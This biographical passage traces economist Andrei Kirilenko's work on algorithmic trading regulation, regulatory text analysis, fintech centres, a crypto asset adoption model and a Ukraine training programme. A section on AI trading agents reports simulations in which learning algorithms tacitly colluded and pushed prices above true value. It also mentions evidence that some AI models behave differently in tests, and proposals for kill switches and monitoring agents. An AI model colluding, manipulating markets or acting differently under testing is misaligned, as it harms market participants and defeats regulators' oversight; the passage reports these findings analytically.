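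The identifier was an easy case, however, because a firm reveals almost nothing by having one, while its source code may be its most valuable secret. Kirilenko and Lo did not specify who would inspect the code, how many programmers that would take, who would pay them, or what would happen if the code leaked. Worrying about leaks was reasonable, because the CFTC's inspector general found that the agency had weak controls on confidential trading data.

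The CFTC ran into this difficulty when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading in November 2015. The rule would have required some algorithmic traders to keep their source code available for the agency to inspect without a subpoena. After strong objections from the industry, the CFTC softened the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020.

Inspection also has a limit. If, as Kirilenko and Lo argue, sensible programs can combine to make a market fail, an inspector could read every program and still miss the danger.

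### Machine learning for regulators

Some of Kirilenko's other work in these years tried to give regulators better tools. In the flash crash study, he and his co-authors had chosen the thresholds that separated types of trader. In *Discovering the Ecosystem of an Electronic Financial Market with a Dynamic Machine-Learning Method* (2013), he and the statisticians Shawn Mankad and George Michailidis instead used an unsupervised algorithm, which finds groups without predefined categories. It found five lasting groups in E-mini trading records: high-frequency traders, market makers, opportunistic traders, fundamental traders and small traders. These closely resemble the earlier categories, which is reassuring, but both sets come from the same market, and traders in other markets may divide differently.

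Kirilenko also worked with Steve Yang, Peter Beling, William Scherer and others on using inverse reinforcement learning to identify a trader's strategy from its orders. In reinforcement learning, a program has a goal and learns by trial and error how to reach it. The inverse method starts from a trader's actions and estimates the goal that would explain them. For example, a trader that sells whenever its inventory grows probably puts a high value on keeping it small.

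In a 2012 test on a simulated E-mini market, the method distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies more than 90 percent of the time. A 2015 version identified traders in real market data with over 95 percent accuracy. This would help regulators sort thousands of anonymous accounts, but it is easier than catching a manipulator who is trying to make their trading look like someone else's.

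The paper on public comments grew out of Kirilenko's job at the CFTC. US agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. Kirilenko had helped ensure that the CFTC weighed the comments on its Dodd-Frank rules, and noticed that the legal language could be reduced to clusters of basic words. Lynch (2014), in *Academics devise formula to gauge how well U.S. regulators listen*, described RegRank, the algorithm Kirilenko built with Mankad and Michailidis. It scores a text by how often it uses words classed as favourable or hostile to regulation, so that researchers can check whether a final rule has moved towards the comments. The three researchers applied it to 104 proposed rules, 67 final rules and about 60,000 comments, and concluded that the agency adjusts its rules in response.

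Of these comments, only those from finance professionals, such as traders, asset managers and bankers, significantly predicted the score of the final rule. Newspapers had missed the passage reporting this, but a reader of mathbabe's *Lobbyists have another reason to dominate public commenting* (2014), a post on a mathematician's blog, quoted it. Kenney (2014), in *Do Regulators Listen to the Public?*, therefore summed up the study as evidence that agencies listen mainly to insiders.

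Even that goes a little beyond the evidence. Professionals may be better at guessing what the agency already intends to do. Their letters would then predict the rule without changing it. Word counts are also a rough guide to what people want, since someone who writes an angry letter about manipulation may want a stricter rule.

The journal version, *On the formation of Dodd-Frank Act derivatives regulations* (Mankad, Michailidis and Kirilenko, 2019), had a different main finding. It examined 157 proposed rules, the 73 final rules that resulted, and about 30,000 comments. It measured the length, tone and topics of each text and timed each step. The CFTC tended to propose rules on how firms must behave before it had defined which firms the rules covered. A company could therefore read a new reporting requirement for swap dealers without knowing whether it counted as one.

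The three authors see this as a strategy for extending the agency's reach. Rules from the first 400 days were on average about 12,700 words shorter than later ones, had a higher share of legal terms, and changed more before they became final. Haste might also explain some of this, since the CFTC had many rules to write. Individual investors and other members of the public commented on only 78 of the 157 proposals, while exchanges, brokers and clearing houses commented on 143.

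### AI trading agents, 2025 and 2026

The programs that worried Kirilenko and Lo in 2013 mostly followed their owners' instructions. Regulators now also have to think about AI agents that work out strategies for themselves. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52 percent of finance firms already used such agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, that agents in trading still did mostly lower-risk work such as research.

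Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, warned that agents which react alike to the same event could worsen a fall in prices, much as similar hedge funds did in 2007. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. She also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

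In April the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By June it was going further. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called Breeden's speech a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

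The simulations and kill switches would fit Kirilenko and Lo's principles of systems engineering and heavy safeguards, although Breeden does not cite them. Their principle of platform neutrality looks harder to defend. Breeden asked whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient, since nobody wrote them for autonomous agents and a person cannot realistically approve every action. A regulator could still stay neutral about databases and operating systems while applying different rules to programs that learn and programs that do not.

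Itay Goldstein, of the Wharton School, gave a reason to do so in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the same forum. He, Winston Dou and Yan Ji built simulated markets in which the speculators were learning algorithms. Each algorithm keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation, and updates it after every trade. If an entry is 100, the latest result points to 50, and new results get a weight of one tenth, the entry becomes 95. At first the algorithm often tries actions at random, and later it mostly picks the one with the highest estimate.

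Speculators who compete trade aggressively on what they know, which moves the price and reduces one another's profits, whereas a cartel would hold back. Goldstein and his colleagues found that the algorithms often learned to hold back without communicating. When there was little random trading in the market, they learned that a large price move would set off aggressive trading by the others, so restraint was more profitable. When there was a lot of random trading, they learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trading altogether. Collusion disappeared when the amount of random trading was in between. Algorithms that could also plan ahead learned to push a price beyond the asset's true value and profit from traders who followed the trend.

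This is a serious problem for the transparency principle, because the source code for such an algorithm would show how it learns but contain no instruction to collude. Regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent, and Goldstein thinks they may have to change that approach.

He is too confident, however, that the results will carry over to real markets. He argues that algorithms, unlike people, cannot detect that they are in an experiment. That is true of an algorithm that relies on a simple table of values, but Breeden mentioned evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests. New firms also enter real markets, and one that trades aggressively could break up a tacit cartel.

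If reading code is not enough, regulators can watch what the agents do. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) proposed four layers of oversight. Modules beside each AI model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds, and each firm would run its own checks on all its models. Regulators would host agents that collect anonymised data from many firms and look for signs of collusion or instability, while independent auditors would check the other three layers. The regulators' agents resemble the auditing programs that Kirilenko and Lo wanted, but they would look across firms, where collusion and herding occur. They would also need a steady supply of data from competing firms, and regulators would have to decide how much to collect and when an unusual pattern justifies stopping a firm from trading.

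## Imperial College and Cambridge since 2015

Kirilenko left MIT in August 2015 for Imperial College Business School in London, where he became the first director of its Centre for Global Finance and Technology. The centre studied financial technology, which covers anything from paying by phone to automated trading. According to SUERF, he was also a visiting professor of finance at the school.

In *How will data and fintech change the world*, written after an event in March 2016, Kirilenko listed the centre's main subjects as blockchain and digital payments, automated markets and high-frequency trading, and clearing, the process that makes sure both sides of a trade deliver what they promised. He wanted the research to feed into degree courses and executive training, and in another article for Imperial he said the centre would also advise policymakers and regulators. He called Imperial "a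 hardcore sand box for the geeks" and thought it suited the work because it is a technology university in a financial capital.

Kirilenko and Andrew Lo had argued that regulators should treat a market as a system of software, machines and people. In London, he applied this idea to careers in finance. BusinessBecause's *UK bschool duo to launch fintech courses* quotes him describing markets and financial institutions as "server farms" and predicting that the next leaders of finance would be engineers, not traders or investment bankers.

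In the centre's course on algorithmic trading, teams of students used an open-source platform to build a hedge fund, including its risk management and automated trading, and pitched it to people who work in the markets. Students also visited the New York Stock Exchange and computer-driven hedge funds. In TopMBA's *Imperial Business School Takes the Lead in the Fintech Area*, Kirilenko said that teaching this subject in front of a whiteboard was almost impossible.

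The American bank Citi funded the centre, which grew out of the bank's existing relationship with Imperial. Naveed Sultan, who ran the Citi division that manages companies' cash and finances their trade, chaired the advisory board.

The centre also worked with Citi on the Digital Money Index, which measures how ready countries are to move from cash and cheques to cards and other electronic payments. The index, which does not cover cryptocurrencies, sorts 84 countries into four groups, from "incipient" to "materially ready". Citi (2019) reported that overall readiness had improved by 5.5 percent in five years and that 18 countries had moved up a group. The least ready countries typically lacked communications networks and basic financial services, while more advanced ones had problems with the supply and uptake of digital payments.

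Citi sells financial services to companies and governments, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. The index is partly a bank's market research, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The index was in its sixth year in 2019, so it is older than the centre, and it continued after Kirilenko left. Imperial now calls the centre the Centre for Financial Technology. In Imperial Business School's *Citi launches latest Digital Money Index*, Deeph Chana, then co-director of the centre, called the index a core part of a multi-year collaboration with Citi. Singleton reported in *Naveed Sultan is appointed Co-Director of the Centre for Financial Technology* that Sultan later became co-director alongside Gilles Chemla.

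### Which crypto assets will investors choose?

At Imperial, Kirilenko tried to work out who would want cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. People were not using them for shopping as much as early supporters had expected. In *The Smart Money*, a June 2018 Imperial College London feature, he suggested that the real users might be machines, saying "maybe we need money for computers". A driverless taxi, for example, might have to pay tolls, and ordinary electronic payments might be too slow. He expected computers' demand for money to differ from people's in speed, scale and usefulness.

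His main paper on crypto assets dealt with human investors instead. He began it with Silvia Bartolucci, a colleague at the Imperial centre, and they had a preliminary draft by June 2019. In *A model of the optimal selection of crypto assets* (2020), they asked which of the thousands of existing crypto assets would survive. A crypto asset is a digital asset that people issue and transfer using cryptography. Its transactions are recorded in a ledger, often a blockchain, that many computers hold copies of.

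Bartolucci and Kirilenko described each asset by two numbers between 0 and 1. *Security* is how well its cryptography resists outside attackers. A thief who works out an owner's private key, the secret code that authorises transfers, can take the assets, and the owner cannot get them back. *Stability* is how well the asset's governance and network resist attack from within, for example by someone who gains control of more than half of a network that decides by majority. An asset is also more stable if an identifiable institution, such as a central bank, backs it.

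They divided both scales at 0.5, which gives four classes:

| Class | Description | Security | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank digital currency | A national currency in digital form | High | High |
| Stablecoin | An asset with a value tied to a currency, a commodity or other assets | Low | High |
| Cryptocurrency | A decentralised currency, such as Bitcoin | High | Low |
| Crypto token | An asset built on an existing blockchain, often giving access to a service | Low | Low |

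In the model, investors choose with the help of an imaginary app, much like one that recommends films. An investor compares two randomly chosen assets and proposes moving some adoption from the first to the second, where adoption means the probability that people invest in an asset. The app then calculates a probability of recommending the move:

*P* = 1 / [(1 + e^(*β*₀Δ*R*)) × (1 + e^(*β*₁Δ*s*)) × (1 + e^(*β*₂Δ*ξ*))]

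Δ*R* is the total expected return on all the assets before the move minus the total after it. Δ*s* is the first asset's security minus the second's, and Δ*ξ* is the same difference in stability. The *β* values represent the investor's tastes. *β*₁ and *β*₂ are positive for someone who prefers safe assets, near zero for someone indifferent to risk, and negative for someone who likes risk.

Suppose a token scores 0.2 on both features and a central bank currency scores 0.8 on both. If every *β* is 1 and the total expected return stays the same, the probability of moving from the token to the currency is about 21 percent, and that of the opposite move is about 6 percent. If *β*₁ and *β*₂ are −2, these probabilities become about 3 and 30 percent.

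Bartolucci and Kirilenko ran this process with up to 300 assets and half as many investors for several hundred rounds. Each accepted move changed the two assets' adoption probabilities by 0.1. Expected returns also changed after each round, with larger random swings for less stable assets.

When every *β* was 1, central bank currencies and stablecoins became the most widely adopted assets. When investors hardly cared about either feature, every class had an adoption probability of about a half. Investors who liked risk favoured cryptocurrencies and tokens, while those who cared only about security chose central bank currencies and cryptocurrencies.

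These results mostly follow from the assumptions, since investors who like safe assets choose them. Even the success of stablecoins over cryptocurrencies when every *β* was 1 seems to come from a modelling choice. Stability counts twice, because it enters the formula for *P* in the same way as security and also determines how much returns fluctuate.

Tokens did better when some investors liked risk and others avoided it than when every investor had the group's average attitude to risk. A forecast based on an average investor can therefore be wrong even if the average is right.

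Bartolucci and Kirilenko also found that a change in the mix of assets can have the same effect as a change in taste. A market with mostly safe assets and a *β* of 1 gave about the same adoption as an evenly mixed market with a *β* of 3.65. They presented this as a way for investors to adjust to a changing market, but it also makes the model harder to use for forecasting. A forecaster who knew only which assets people had adopted could not tell whether investors strongly preferred safety or had many safe assets to choose from. The forecaster would have to measure tastes separately, and the paper does not estimate them from data.

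The model also keeps the number of assets fixed, so none can fail and no new ones can appear. This is a serious limitation in a study of which assets will survive. An asset also cannot improve its security as it becomes popular, though Bartolucci and Kirilenko suggested adding this later. They made their simulation code public, so other researchers can try different assumptions.

The study is better understood as a way to work out what would follow if investors had particular tastes, although Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto selection* (2021) presented it as a guide to which crypto assets may become more widespread.

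### The move to Cambridge

Kirilenko joined Cambridge Judge Business School in July 2019, before the crypto paper came out. In January 2021 the school still described him as a Reader, a senior academic rank below professor. By July 2022 it had made him Professor of Finance.

He is also founding director of the Cambridge Centre for Finance, Technology and Regulation, which existed by January 2021. Its stated aims are to study crypto assets and the use of technology to comply with regulation, and to work with national and international regulators. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the centre also plans research on technology in banking, insurance, payments and wealth management.

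There is little evidence that the centre has become a sizeable research group. In February 2025 its staff page listed only Kirilenko, and in September 2025 its main page named no papers or events. The centre is separate from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which was studying fintech at the business school before he arrived.

Kirilenko's main new research after the crypto paper was on how financial investors affect commodity markets, a question from his years at the CFTC. In *Measuring Financial Investor Presence Through Term Structure Deflection*, Adams, Collot and Kirilenko (2021) studied the term structure of futures prices, meaning the prices of contracts for successive delivery dates. They argued that when financial investors put a lot of money into commodities, their buying pushes the prices of contracts close to delivery out of line with the rest.

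Slides for a talk in August 2022 explain the idea by comparing it to a beam with a weight on its free end. An engineer who knows the beam's properties can work out the force from how far the end has moved. Similarly, the three economists wanted to infer the amount of financial buying from the distortion in prices.

This approach has the advantage of using futures prices, which are public, whereas Kirilenko's earlier commodity study with Ing-Haw Cheng and Wei Xiong relied on trading records. But it is hard to know what the prices would have been without the investors, because a shortage of oil, for example, can also raise the price of contracts close to delivery. The Commodity & Energy Markets Association gave the paper a best paper prize, shared with a study of oil supply.

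### A plan for Ukraine's financial sector

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Kirilenko led a training programme for people in the country's financial sector. The idea came from Kate Shcheglova-Goldfinch, who managed fintech projects at Ukraine's central bank. She was taking a Cambridge fintech course when the invasion began and finished her assignments in bomb shelters. She thought Ukrainian financiers should meet to plan for the economy after the war, and within three months she was discussing a programme with the dean of the business school.

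The National Bank of Ukraine announced that its training course with Cambridge Judge Business School would start on 25 July 2022 (*NBU and Cambridge Judge Business School Launch Unique Training Program*). Mastercard and Deloitte in Ukraine supported the course, which was part of the central bank's strategy for developing fintech up to 2025. Participants paid no fee but raised £13,000 for the Ukrainian armed forces. Kirilenko compared knowledge to the arms that Britain was supplying, calling it "an equally powerful weapon".

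Cambridge Judge Business School's *Rebuilding Ukraine's financial sector* (2022) gives the fullest account of the course. The 50 participants included a commissioner from Ukraine's securities regulator, a project manager from the US aid agency's office in Ukraine, and people from technology firms. Five Cambridge academics and 20 outside speakers and consultants taught them about digital finance, data protection, and environmental and social policy. The participants then split into five groups, each of which wrote a vision for the financial sector. They combined these into one strategy and presented it to Ukraine's central bank, securities regulator and digital ministry, and to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

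The school's account of the strategy gives themes but few specific proposals. One problem was how to connect places that had lost their payment terminals and internet access with parts of the country that were already highly digital. Participants also wanted rebuilding to make Ukraine less dependent on a centralised energy system and to help veterans and traumatised families return to ordinary life.

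It is hard to tell how much influence the plan had. In December 2022 the school reported that its priorities were being put into practice, and cited the central bank's design for the e-hryvnia, a digital version of the national currency. The bank had published the design the month before. Participants had discussed an existing draft of it, so the programme may have improved the e-hryvnia but did not invent it.

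The programme had a clearer result when Kirilenko and several participants joined an advisory group on virtual assets at the securities regulator, under the commissioner who had taken the course. The group discussed how Ukraine should regulate such assets, though this did not amount to a new rule. Kirilenko wanted to run the programme again but did not yet have the money.

He also said that Ukrainians had come to depend on cryptocurrencies to pay for soldiers' supplies and children's medicine. His own model does not account for how useful an asset is for wartime payments, because it describes an asset only by its security and stability.

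In *Rethinking Ukraine's economy*, a commentary for the Kyiv Independent, Kirilenko asked what kind of economy Ukraine has. He argued that lenders, allied governments and private investors need a realistic macroeconomic framework to answer this. Without one, figures for growth, inflation, trade and investment are hard to interpret. Imports, for instance, could rise because households have more to spend or because foreign aid is paying for replacement equipment, and how long the rise could last would depend heavily on the cause.

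### Roles in 2026 and views on AI

In July 2026 Cambridge Judge Business School still listed Kirilenko as Professor of Finance and founding director of his centre. *Professor Andrei Kirilenko*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, listed the same professorship in August 2026. He also belongs to a network of British fintech academics, according to Z/Yen's undated *Launch of the UK Fintech Academic Network*.

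The Stevens Institute of Technology, in New Jersey, listed him as a board member in July 2026. Its biography also lists him as a research fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a London-based network of economists. The fellowship listing may be out of date, since the biography still gives his title as Reader.

The Cambridge profile lists no paper later than 2020 and no press coverage after February 2023. Kirilenko does not appear to have published a paper or given an interview about machine learning or AI in finance from 2024 to 2026. He has said nothing on record about AI alignment or the risks of advanced AI.
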